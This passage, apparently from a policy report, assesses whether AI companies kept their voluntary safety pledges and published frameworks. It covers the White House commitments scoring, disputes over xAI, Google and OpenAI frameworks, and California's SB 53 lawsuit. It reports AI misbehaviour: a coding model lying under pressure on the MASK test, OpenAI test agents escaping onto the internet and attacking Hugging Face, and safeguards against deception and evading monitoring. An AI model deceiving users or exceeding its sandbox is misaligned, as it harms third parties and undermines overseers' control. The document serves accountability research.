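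From 2005, every member had to have an accredited outside firm certify its management system, with the first round of audits due by the end of 2007 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). In the published version of that study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with other companies at 821 plants, before and after the change, and found no discernible effect on emissions on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either.

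A likely reason is that certifiers checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them, but did not require it to keep pollution below any particular level. Certification of this kind can still be useful. The draft by Vidovic and colleagues cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also relies on outside audits, in which certified plants cut their emissions more than others did.

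Laws and regulations also came to cover much of what members had originally promised. They applied to 13% of the programme's activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so a company that still took credit for those activities would mostly have been taking credit for obeying the law.

### What "net zero" covers

Jiang and colleagues examined whether companies did what they had promised. The *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor*, which the research group NewClimate Institute produces with the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, grades large companies on the transparency and integrity of the climate pledges themselves. This includes whether a company discloses enough for outsiders to understand what it has promised.

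A headline pledge such as "net zero by 2050" may not show which emissions a company is counting. Companies divide their emissions into those from their own operations (scope 1), the energy they buy (scope 2), and their suppliers and customers (scope 3). If scope 3 makes up 90% of a company's emissions, a promise to halve "its" emissions that counts only scopes 1 and 2 would cut the total by 5%. The headline also may not show how little the company plans to cut soon. The Monitor's 2024 edition examined 51 companies with net-zero pledges and found that their plans amounted to a median cut of about 30% by 2030, including supply chains, according to Trellis' *Steeper corporate emissions cuts needed*. The Monitor's benchmark for limiting global warming to 1.5°C was a cut of at least 43%.

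The latest edition, NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025), assessed 20 companies in technology, fashion, food and car manufacturing. None received even the middle grade, according to Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025). The low grades may be deserved, but the graders also have a cause to promote. Carbon Market Watch presented the grades as a reason for governments to regulate companies more strictly, and that argument is stronger when every company does badly.

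Companies can reasonably answer such criticism by pointing out that another outside body has already approved many of their targets. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks whether corporate targets are consistent with international climate goals, had approved those of 1,859 companies by the end of 2022. NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* argues that approved targets often contain loopholes and rely on questionable accounting. If so, a company can follow the leading standard in good faith and still get a poor grade, because the two outside scorers disagree about what a good target is.

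Companies can also deny that a headline pledge was ever a commitment. The meat producer JBS said its net-zero pledge was "never a promise", according to DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* (2025). Customers who had taken it as one would have had good reason to object.

The graders accept that emissions are an imperfect measure. NewClimate Institute's *Transition-specific alignment targets* notes that a company's scope 3 figures may not be comparable from year to year, because its business changes. It adds that a growing newcomer may emit more while helping its industry emit less. An example would be an electric car maker that takes customers from petrol car makers.

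### What carries over to AI pledges

The clearest lesson for scoring AI companies is to start from the original list of pledges. In the emissions data, leaving out the dropped targets raised the success rate from 61% to 88%. AI companies also replace and retire safety goals, so a scorer who starts from a company's current website will miss the ones no longer listed.

It is much harder to estimate whether a dropped AI pledge would have been met. Jiang and colleagues could do this for emissions pledges because emissions are measured in tonnes and companies kept reporting them. Most AI safety pledges have no unit of measurement or reporting standard. If a company promises to "invest in security" and later deletes the promise, there is no figure to show whether it was on course to keep it. Even the chemical plants' output data were full of errors after years of compulsory reporting, so a common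 reporting form for AI companies would help only if someone checked the entries.

Some AI pledges are easy to verify, such as a promise to publish a system card with each new model. But like the Responsible Care codes, these tend to specify an activity and not a result. It is also harder to tell whether an AI pledge made any difference. King and Lenox could compare Responsible Care members with hundreds of similar companies that had not joined, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers.

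The Gujarat experiment is most relevant to the outside evaluators that AI companies let test their models. The companies usually choose these evaluators and control their access, which gives the evaluators a reason to avoid offending them. That isn't enough to conclude that they make up results, as many of Gujarat's auditors did. Those auditors sold cheap, routine reports that few people read, while AI evaluators publish some of their work and depend on their reputation among researchers. Duflo and colleagues thought reputation might keep auditors more honest in markets with only a few firms, but added that in the United States it had not been enough without regulation.

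AI companies could copy parts of the Gujarat system. They could pay into a common fund, let someone else assign the evaluators, and have a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. The repeat tests would be the hardest part to arrange. In Gujarat, an engineering college could arrive unannounced and measure the same chimney with standard equipment. A second AI evaluator would need access to the same version of the model with the same safeguards and settings, which only the company can provide at present. The Gujarat plants also reduced their pollution because a regulator that could cut off their electricity was reading the reports. More accurate scoring of an AI company's pledges may have less effect on its behavior if nobody with similar powers acts on the scores.

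## The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, the closest the AI industry has come to a program like Responsible Care. All the companies signed nearly the same text, so outsiders can compare them, and several have also described their own progress.

### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). In plain words, each company promised to:

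1. red-team its models, which means having staff and outside experts attack them to find dangerous abilities and other faults
2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments
3. protect its unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and disloyal staff
4. reward outsiders who find and report problems
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks
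6. publish what its models can and can't do, how people should and shouldn't use them, and what risks they pose to society
7. research those risks, including bias and loss of privacy
8. support the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help students, workers and citizens to benefit from AI and understand it

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described these as commitments the companies were "making immediately", but did not define what would satisfy them. For example, it did not specify how much red-teaming a company had to do or what counted as protecting children. The privacy group EPIC noted in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies* that the announcement included no way to hold the companies to their commitments. Only the sixth commitment required the companies to publish anything.

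It was also unclear which models the promises covered. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point out that the July text applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company in the first group could therefore have argued that a new model weaker than the best of July 2023 was exempt. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own most advanced one. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered much the same issues.

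### What the companies reported

One year after the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signers what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. It found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, outside reporting and public reporting. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani later summarized these findings in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and scored all 16 companies.

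In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked companies that had signed the White House commitments or a separate 2024 accord on AI and elections to report their progress on each numbered commitment. The replies it published include accounts of the White House commitments from Amazon, Google, Inflection, OpenAI, Palantir and Stability AI. Microsoft received questions about both pledges but answered only those about elections. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) scored only the election accord and did not assess the replies about the White House commitments.

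Several companies listed activities that fit the commitments only loosely. Google cited signing another set of voluntary pledges, made in Seoul in 2024, as progress on sharing information. OpenAI listed stories about its business customers, including the jobs site Indeed, as work to help citizens understand AI. Palantir cited a programme of rewards for finding security flaws, which the White House commitments can't have caused because it started in 2019, four years before Palantir signed them.

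The replies were least complete on protecting model weights. Amazon (2025) described how it encrypts customers' data but did not say how it protects its own weights. Google said it stores its models on its own infrastructure, then described security projects for the wider industry. OpenAI mentioned limits on access and tests of its defences. Neither Google nor OpenAI described the programme for detecting insider threats that the commitment asks for.

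The smaller companies were sometimes more candid. Inflection wrote that it had no formal watermarking system yet and was still "exploring" ways to have independent experts test its models. Stability AI said it had set up its internal red-teaming programme in June 2024, nine months after promising to red-team its models. Palantir explained that it does not mainly develop the kind of models the commitments were written for.

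At least eight of the 16 companies had also published accounts of their own progress. Wang and colleagues single out Anthropic's web page as a good example because it lists every commitment next to what the company says it has done, though they add that it doesn't show whether those actions were enough. Salesforce reported improved red-teaming and less toxic output from one of its features, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

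After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would still keep their commitments, and few would say. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent statements that did not clearly answer the question.

### How the researchers scored 16 companies

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. A company earned a point if its public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Scoring all 16 companies required 480 decisions.

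The researchers counted only material that the companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. For each decision, they read the company's main documents and used an AI search tool to look for others. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship model. They gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did other things that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

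Two of the researchers scored every item separately, each supplying a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%, and all four researchers settled the rest by discussion. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. If each scorer had awarded points at random about 53% of the time, which is close to the final average, they would have agreed on half the decisions. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

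κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually call 0.51 moderate, but Wang and colleagues describe their agreement as substantial. They blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. They also refined the criteria for each indicator while scoring, so they had not fixed all of them before seeing the evidence. But they published every score with its justification, so readers can challenge individual decisions.

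### The results

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points, or 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before. The average score is 54% in the abstract of the published conference paper, 53.3% in its text and 52% on the conference's web page.

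The averages for each commitment varied much more:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Rewarding outside reports | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Helping with society's challenges | 3 | 35% |

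The 17% for protecting weights comes from the paper's abstract, which also reports that 11 companies scored zero on this commitment, but elsewhere the paper gives 22.9%. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which the text lists among the 11 companies with no points, while the tables in the full version of the study give it all three possible points. The 16 companies could have earned 48 points in total, and they earned eight (17%) without Palantir's three or 11 (23%) with them. Palantir says it has few weights of its own to protect, so neither zero nor three makes much sense as its score.

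The 92% for marking AI-generated content is also misleading, because companies that make no audio or images automatically received full marks. The eight that make them averaged 84%. Anthropic received four of its 24 points automatically. Without those four indicators, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%. The change is small for Anthropic, but automatic points make up a larger share of a weaker company's score. The Brennan Center's review of the election accord handled this problem better by marking such items "not applicable".

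The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies developing the most advanced models. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because membership counted as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information. Those indicators were worth two of the 30 points, so they can explain at most seven percentage points of the gap. The members may have done more to keep their promises, but they are also mostly large or prominent companies that publish a lot about their models.

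### From a promise to a zero

Anthropic's score for restricting access to its weights shows how much a single decision can depend on interpretation. Under the commitment, protecting weights "includes limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues turned this into the indicator "Limiting weight-level access to relevant personnel".

The scorers relied mainly on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. They found that it described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that the company restricted access to the weights, so they gave Anthropic zero. They used the same policy to give Anthropic the other two points for protecting weights, one for its cybersecurity practices and one for a programme to detect insider threats.

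This decision was defensible but close. The cybersecurity practices that earned a point included "two-party controls", which normally require a second person to approve a sensitive action. Another scorer might have counted these as a limit on access too, which would have given Anthropic 25 points and tied it with OpenAI for first place.

Anthropic is very unlikely to let all its staff copy its most valuable models. The zero means that the scorers did not find a specific enough public statement, and the same could be true of many other zeros in the study.

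### Does silence count as failure?

Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done, so a company could have kept all seven and still scored zero on them. This is the main objection to the study, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge it. They also accept that a company may have good reasons for not publishing, such as protecting its security or the confidentiality of information it shares with a government.

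They defend their method on several grounds. The companies made these promises publicly, had spoken in favour of transparency and could raise their own scores by publishing more. One purpose of the commitments was to earn the public's trust, which is difficult if the public can't tell whether the companies kept them. Each indicator for protecting model weights was also met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could disclose something without helping thieves. For example, a company reveals very little by announcing that it has a programme to detect insider threats.

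These are good reasons for companies to disclose more, but they don't show that a silent company broke its promise. The study's score is best read as the share of promised actions for which a company had published adequate evidence by the end of 2024. The abstract's description of companies' "systemically poor performance" on protecting model weights encourages readers to conclude more than that.

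The score can also be too high. The researchers checked whether a company had described an action, but they lacked the access to confirm that it had taken place. A company with poor security and a well-written policy would score better than one that had good security but hadn't published an account of it.

The objection is much weaker for the sixth commitment, under which the companies promised to publish reports, so a missing report on a covered model is a failure. By the study's standard, only five of the 16 companies had adequately reported their safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This finding is more damaging than the low score for protecting weights, though it has received less emphasis.

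*How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center's assessment of the election accord, also used a single rating for "Commitment not met or no information provided". Companies that had not submitted a report received 65.5% of those ratings. This was easier to justify than in the White House case, because the accord included a promise of transparency to the public and companies had several opportunities to report. But the Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without checking them, so its scores also depended partly on how well a company described its work.

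Public evidence can't show how many of the silent companies kept their promises to the White House, but the replies to the Brennan Center allow a comparison in a few cases.

### Where the companies and the scorers disagree

Judging by Inflection's reply to the Brennan Center, the study scored the company too low on one commitment and too high on another. Inflection said that it encrypts its weights and lets only authorised staff who have had extra background checks handle them. If it had published this before the cut-off, it might have earned two of the three points for protecting weights, but it got none. The study gave Inflection full marks for marking AI-generated content, even though the company admitted that it had no formal watermarking system. This was probably because companies that don't make audio or images get automatic credit. No outsider checked Inflection's account of its security,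 so it may be incomplete or too flattering. Its admission about watermarking is easier to believe because it went against the company's interest.

Outside researchers disagreed about OpenAI's rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. OpenAI told the Brennan Center that it pays between $200 and $20,000 for such reports, and Wang and colleagues gave it full marks. But in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with the models themselves. He acknowledged that the commitment was so vague that a programme with such gaps arguably complied.

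Salesforce claimed credit for a similar programme, but Wang and colleagues gave it no points because Salesforce did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. That was a fair reading of the commitment, which is about weaknesses in AI. But if Stein-Perlman was right about OpenAI, the two companies' programmes may have differed less than their scores of 100% and 0% suggest.

Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about what its models could do. Wang and colleagues counted that only as public reporting, and required companies to share more with each other or with governments than they made public. Meta still scored 75% on this commitment, mainly because it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. The scorers assumed that members share information there, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

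The disagreement over OpenAI's system cards should be the easiest to settle, because anyone can read them. OpenAI told the Brennan Center, in almost the same words as the commitment, that its cards discuss limitations that affect how people should use its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI no points for reporting limitations or appropriate uses. Each side may be right by its own test, because Wang and colleagues required limitations specific to the model and looked only at the flagship, whereas OpenAI was describing its cards in general.

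The study was probably too strict about helping citizens to understand AI, for which it gave all 16 companies zero. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft launched a $2 million fund that paid for, among other things, AI training and a guide for older Americans. Microsoft said the guide went out to a community of 500,000 people. The fund looks like the kind of initiative the companies had promised to support, even if $2 million is a small sum for either of them. OpenAI's stories about its customers, however, are closer to advertising than to public education.

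## Disputes over whether xAI, Google and OpenAI followed their safety frameworks

Unlike the White House commitments, a safety framework is written by the company itself, and it may specify a test, a limit and what the company will do if a model exceeds that limit. Outsiders can then argue that the company broke a particular rule. Critics have done so over several releases by xAI, Google and OpenAI since August 2025.

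### The Seoul pledge and SB 53

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea that they would publish safety frameworks by 10 February 2025 and follow them. Each framework was supposed to define levels of risk and the safeguards a model would need if it reached them.

The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI safety practices, graded the signatories soon afterwards in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It found that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, and it gave none of them more than a B-. The ten included xAI, even though it had published a draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025, by which time 20 companies had signed. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023 and so has an interest in their success.

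The Seoul pledge carried no penalties, but California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) does. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

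SB 53 lets companies write and change most of the rules themselves, but they must follow what they have published, so breaking a published commitment can be illegal. OpenAI opposed the bill, but in August 2026, after its own models had hacked another company, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Most of the accusations come from the Midas Project, whose Watchtower dashboard records changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out three of the four disputes on the organisation's behalf and argues that companies should not write the standards they are held to. Every violation supports that argument, so the Midas Project has a reason to find them. But the companies have mostly disputed what their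 rules mean rather than the Midas Project's account of what they did.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months after the Seoul deadline. According to Gallagher, it barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a reported MASK score of 71.9%.

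xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. The Midas Project replied that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with such models, since people use them as agents that act on their own. That is a good reason for the limit to cover coding models, but it doesn't show that it did. A better argument is that the rule, as Gallagher describes it, made no exception for them. xAI had published it only a week earlier and could have written an exception if it wanted one.

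In the excerpts that METR collected, the first page of xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" to manage risk, which could mean that the limit was optional. However, METR lists the framework among nine that contain conditions for halting deployment, so METR evidently did not read the whole document as optional.

No authority ruled on the matter. SB 53 was not yet in force, and the governments that received the Seoul promise had no way to penalize xAI for breaking it. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but also places it just below the 50% limit, so it must be the rate of lying. For a score near 50%, a test with 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the model's true rate could easily be above the limit. The score also resembles the many pollution readings just below the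 legal limit that auditors reported in Gujarat, though a single result can't show that xAI aimed to land just under its own limit.

### Google's Deep Think update

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by Gallagher, commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

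When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. After a further question, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

The Midas Project suspects that the first answer was wrong. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Deep Think was already running on the new model. If it was, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. Gallagher words the charge cautiously because the evidence is not conclusive.

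The rise in the score certainly looks material, but some of it may come from longer reasoning rather than a better model, so the previous version of Deep Think would have been a fairer comparison than Gemini 3 Pro. A bigger weakness in the accusation is that the rule as quoted requires Google to evaluate an update but not to publish the results. If Google ran its additional evaluations before the launch, it may have followed the rule even if the Midas Project is right about the model. Google would then have given a misleading answer to a question about safety, which is a different fault from breaking the rule.

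METR also reads Google's framework as committing the company to evaluate its models at particular times, but METR compares companies' written policies and does not judge whether they followed them. The dispute has had no formal outcome. In its reported answers, Google did not say when the additional evaluations took place or what they measured.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "ambiguous" rule

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires "robust and effective safeguards" before the release of any model rated High. For cybersecurity, these include safeguards against misalignment, in which a model might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do.

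OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that a High rating required the extra safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. It published this interpretation of the rule together with its verdict, in the safety report released with the model, as it later did with its definition of "research intern".

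The Midas Project rejected both parts of the defence. It argued that the High rating alone required the safeguards, and that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. It also pointed out that OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

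If the safeguards did fall short of that standard, the verdict depends on two questions:

| What requires the misalignment safeguards | The model lacks long-range autonomy | The model has it |
|---|---|---|
| A High cybersecurity rating alone | Rule broken | Rule broken |
| A High rating together with long-range autonomy | Rule kept | Rule broken |

The Midas Project's accusation therefore holds if OpenAI is wrong about either the framework's wording or the model. OpenAI's position is also harder to defend because it has no reliable test of autonomy, and a company that cannot tell whether a model has a dangerous ability could reasonably have applied the safeguards anyway.

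Other readers sided with the Midas Project on the wording. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. These readers know the subject well, but they tend to favour stricter safety rules, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from readers with no view about OpenAI. A better test would be to show several lawyers the passage as it stood before the release, choosing lawyers who did not know which company wrote it.

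Ambiguous wording would only partly excuse OpenAI, which wrote the framework alone and could have clarified it before the model reached the threshold. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it for much the same reason. But they tend to be more careful about imposing penalties under an unclear rule, so the argument might be weaker in a case under SB 53.

No such case has become public. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Fortune later changed the headline of her article to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation.

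### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the requirements of the new law. (Anthropic also keeps a compliance document separate from its main safety policy. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment to pause development from the main policy.) According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI promises in the framework to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign it a tier from one to three for each. The tier determines which safeguards the model needs.

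OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its work on serious risks, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. On this view, a model assessed under the Preparedness Framework has already had the assessment that matters.

The Midas Project counts at least three violations, because OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It also objects that the older process leaves out some of the risks in the new document. The two sets of categories overlap only in part:

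| Risk that should receive a tier | Closest category in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cybersecurity |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical |
| Harmful manipulation | None |
| Loss of control | None, though AI self-improvement is related |

Fortune's reporters and the Midas Project both found no tiers in the system cards. But Fortune's reporters went too far in writing that no section corresponded to any of the four categories, since OpenAI assessed cybersecurity and rated Astra "critical", the highest level. Publishing that rating makes it unlikely that OpenAI was trying to hide bad news.

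OpenAI also published a good deal of evidence about loss of control but did not assign the risk a tier, although it had promised to. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 50 pages on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model. They cover whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or evades monitoring, and include tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI tied its safeguards to the tier, so without one an outsider can't tell which safeguards it was supposed to apply.

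This looks like the strongest of the four accusations. The rule is specific, and OpenAI wrote it only weeks before the first of the three releases, in a document it prepared for SB 53. OpenAI's best defence may be that it promised to assign tiers but not to publish them, and that it assigned them privately. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, as O'Melveny notes. A summary that left out loss of control would be hard to defend if OpenAI's framework treats it as one of the four main risks.

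The accusation does not seem to have changed OpenAI's practice much. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still assesses the models under the Preparedness Framework's categories. The possible penalties are small. The maximum is $3 million if each of the three releases counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier counts separately. OpenAI was worth $730 billion earlier in the year, according to Gallagher, so even the larger sum is less than 0.002% of its value. A finding that it had broken the law might harm OpenAI more, by damaging its reputation.

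### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened the formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September, while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with state law, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

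California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

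That last allegation is close to an official outside score of whether a company followed its own rules. But the suit rests on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform* on LessWrong, reviewed the claims and remedies and listed none under SB 53. The unfair competition law carries penalties of $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum, although the state is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up some profits. Using these laws may help Bonta because he would not have to establish what OpenAI's framework meant before arguing that the company endangered and misled people.

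OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint about being singled out is fair, but it doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. The court has not yet ruled on these issues. As of early December 2026, Bonta had announced no action under SB 53 over any of the four disputes about frameworks, though his office could be investigating them privately.

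### Who could settle the disputes

Some of the disagreements are about what happened and others are about what a rule means. They call for different people to settle them.

| Question | Kind | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did xAI's 50% limit cover coding models? | Interpretation | xAI, by publishing a clear rule for future models |
| Which model was Deep Think running on, and when did Google test it? | Fact | Google, by releasing dated records |
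| Did Google have to publish those tests? | Interpretation | A court, if the framework was binding under SB 53 |
| Did a High cybersecurity rating alone require misalignment safeguards? | Interpretation | A court |
| Could GPT-5.3-Codex work independently for long periods? | Fact | Outside testers with access to the model and an agreed definition |
| Did OpenAI assign risk tiers privately? | Fact | OpenAI, or the attorney general by subpoena |
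| Did OpenAI have to publish the tiers? | Interpretation | A court |

The companies could easily settle most of the factual questions themselves. Google, for example, could state which model Deep Think used and when the tests took place without giving away many secrets. The autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to settle because "extended periods" could mean an hour or a week. Testers would first have to define the term, and they might disagree about the definition.

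Resolving a dispute over what a safety framework means requires someone whose interpretation both sides must accept. A court could do this, but slowly, and only if the attorney general brings a case. Until a court rules, the company's interpretation prevails in practice because the company decides whether to release the model. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a release.

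Gallagher's preferred model is financial accounting. In the United States, an expert nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules that companies must follow, under a federal regulator's oversight. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which governments would set the outcomes they want and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lighter approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. This is a good argument against writing technical rules into law, but a weaker one against appointing someone to interpret the rules that companies write. A company could do this voluntarily by naming an outside panel in its framework and promising to follow the panel's interpretation.

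### How much outsiders can check

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 whose lead writer is Scott Singer. The guide describes the law as a bargain. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, because they know the most about their models, and in return government bodies gain powers to verify what the companies claim. The guide calls this a "critical first step" but accepts that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI models.

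Some contributors to the guide have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic, and another at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Ball, who was on the advisory group, now works at OpenAI. The contributors probably understand the law unusually well, but these connections are a reason not to treat the guide as fully independent of the companies or the state.

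Critics doubt that California's SB 53 does enough to verify companies' claims. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the law requires no independent audits and creates no dedicated regulator. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That prediction has been largely right so far, since the Midas Project and the press raised the OpenAI disputes and no routine inspection would have done so if they had not. The two views of the law are compatible, because the state can have the power to check a company's claims without a regular procedure for doing so.

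Legal powers do not guarantee access to information either. The attorney general's office says in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI describes its cooperation differently, and the dispute is now in court. If the office's account is accurate, even an office that can issue subpoenas struggled to find out what happened in a major incident, so a nonprofit has little chance of learning whether a company followed a rule about internal testing.

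The problem extends beyond California. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts from 30 countries, found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. According to Gallagher's summary, the report described the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain and outside assessments of compliance as still limited.

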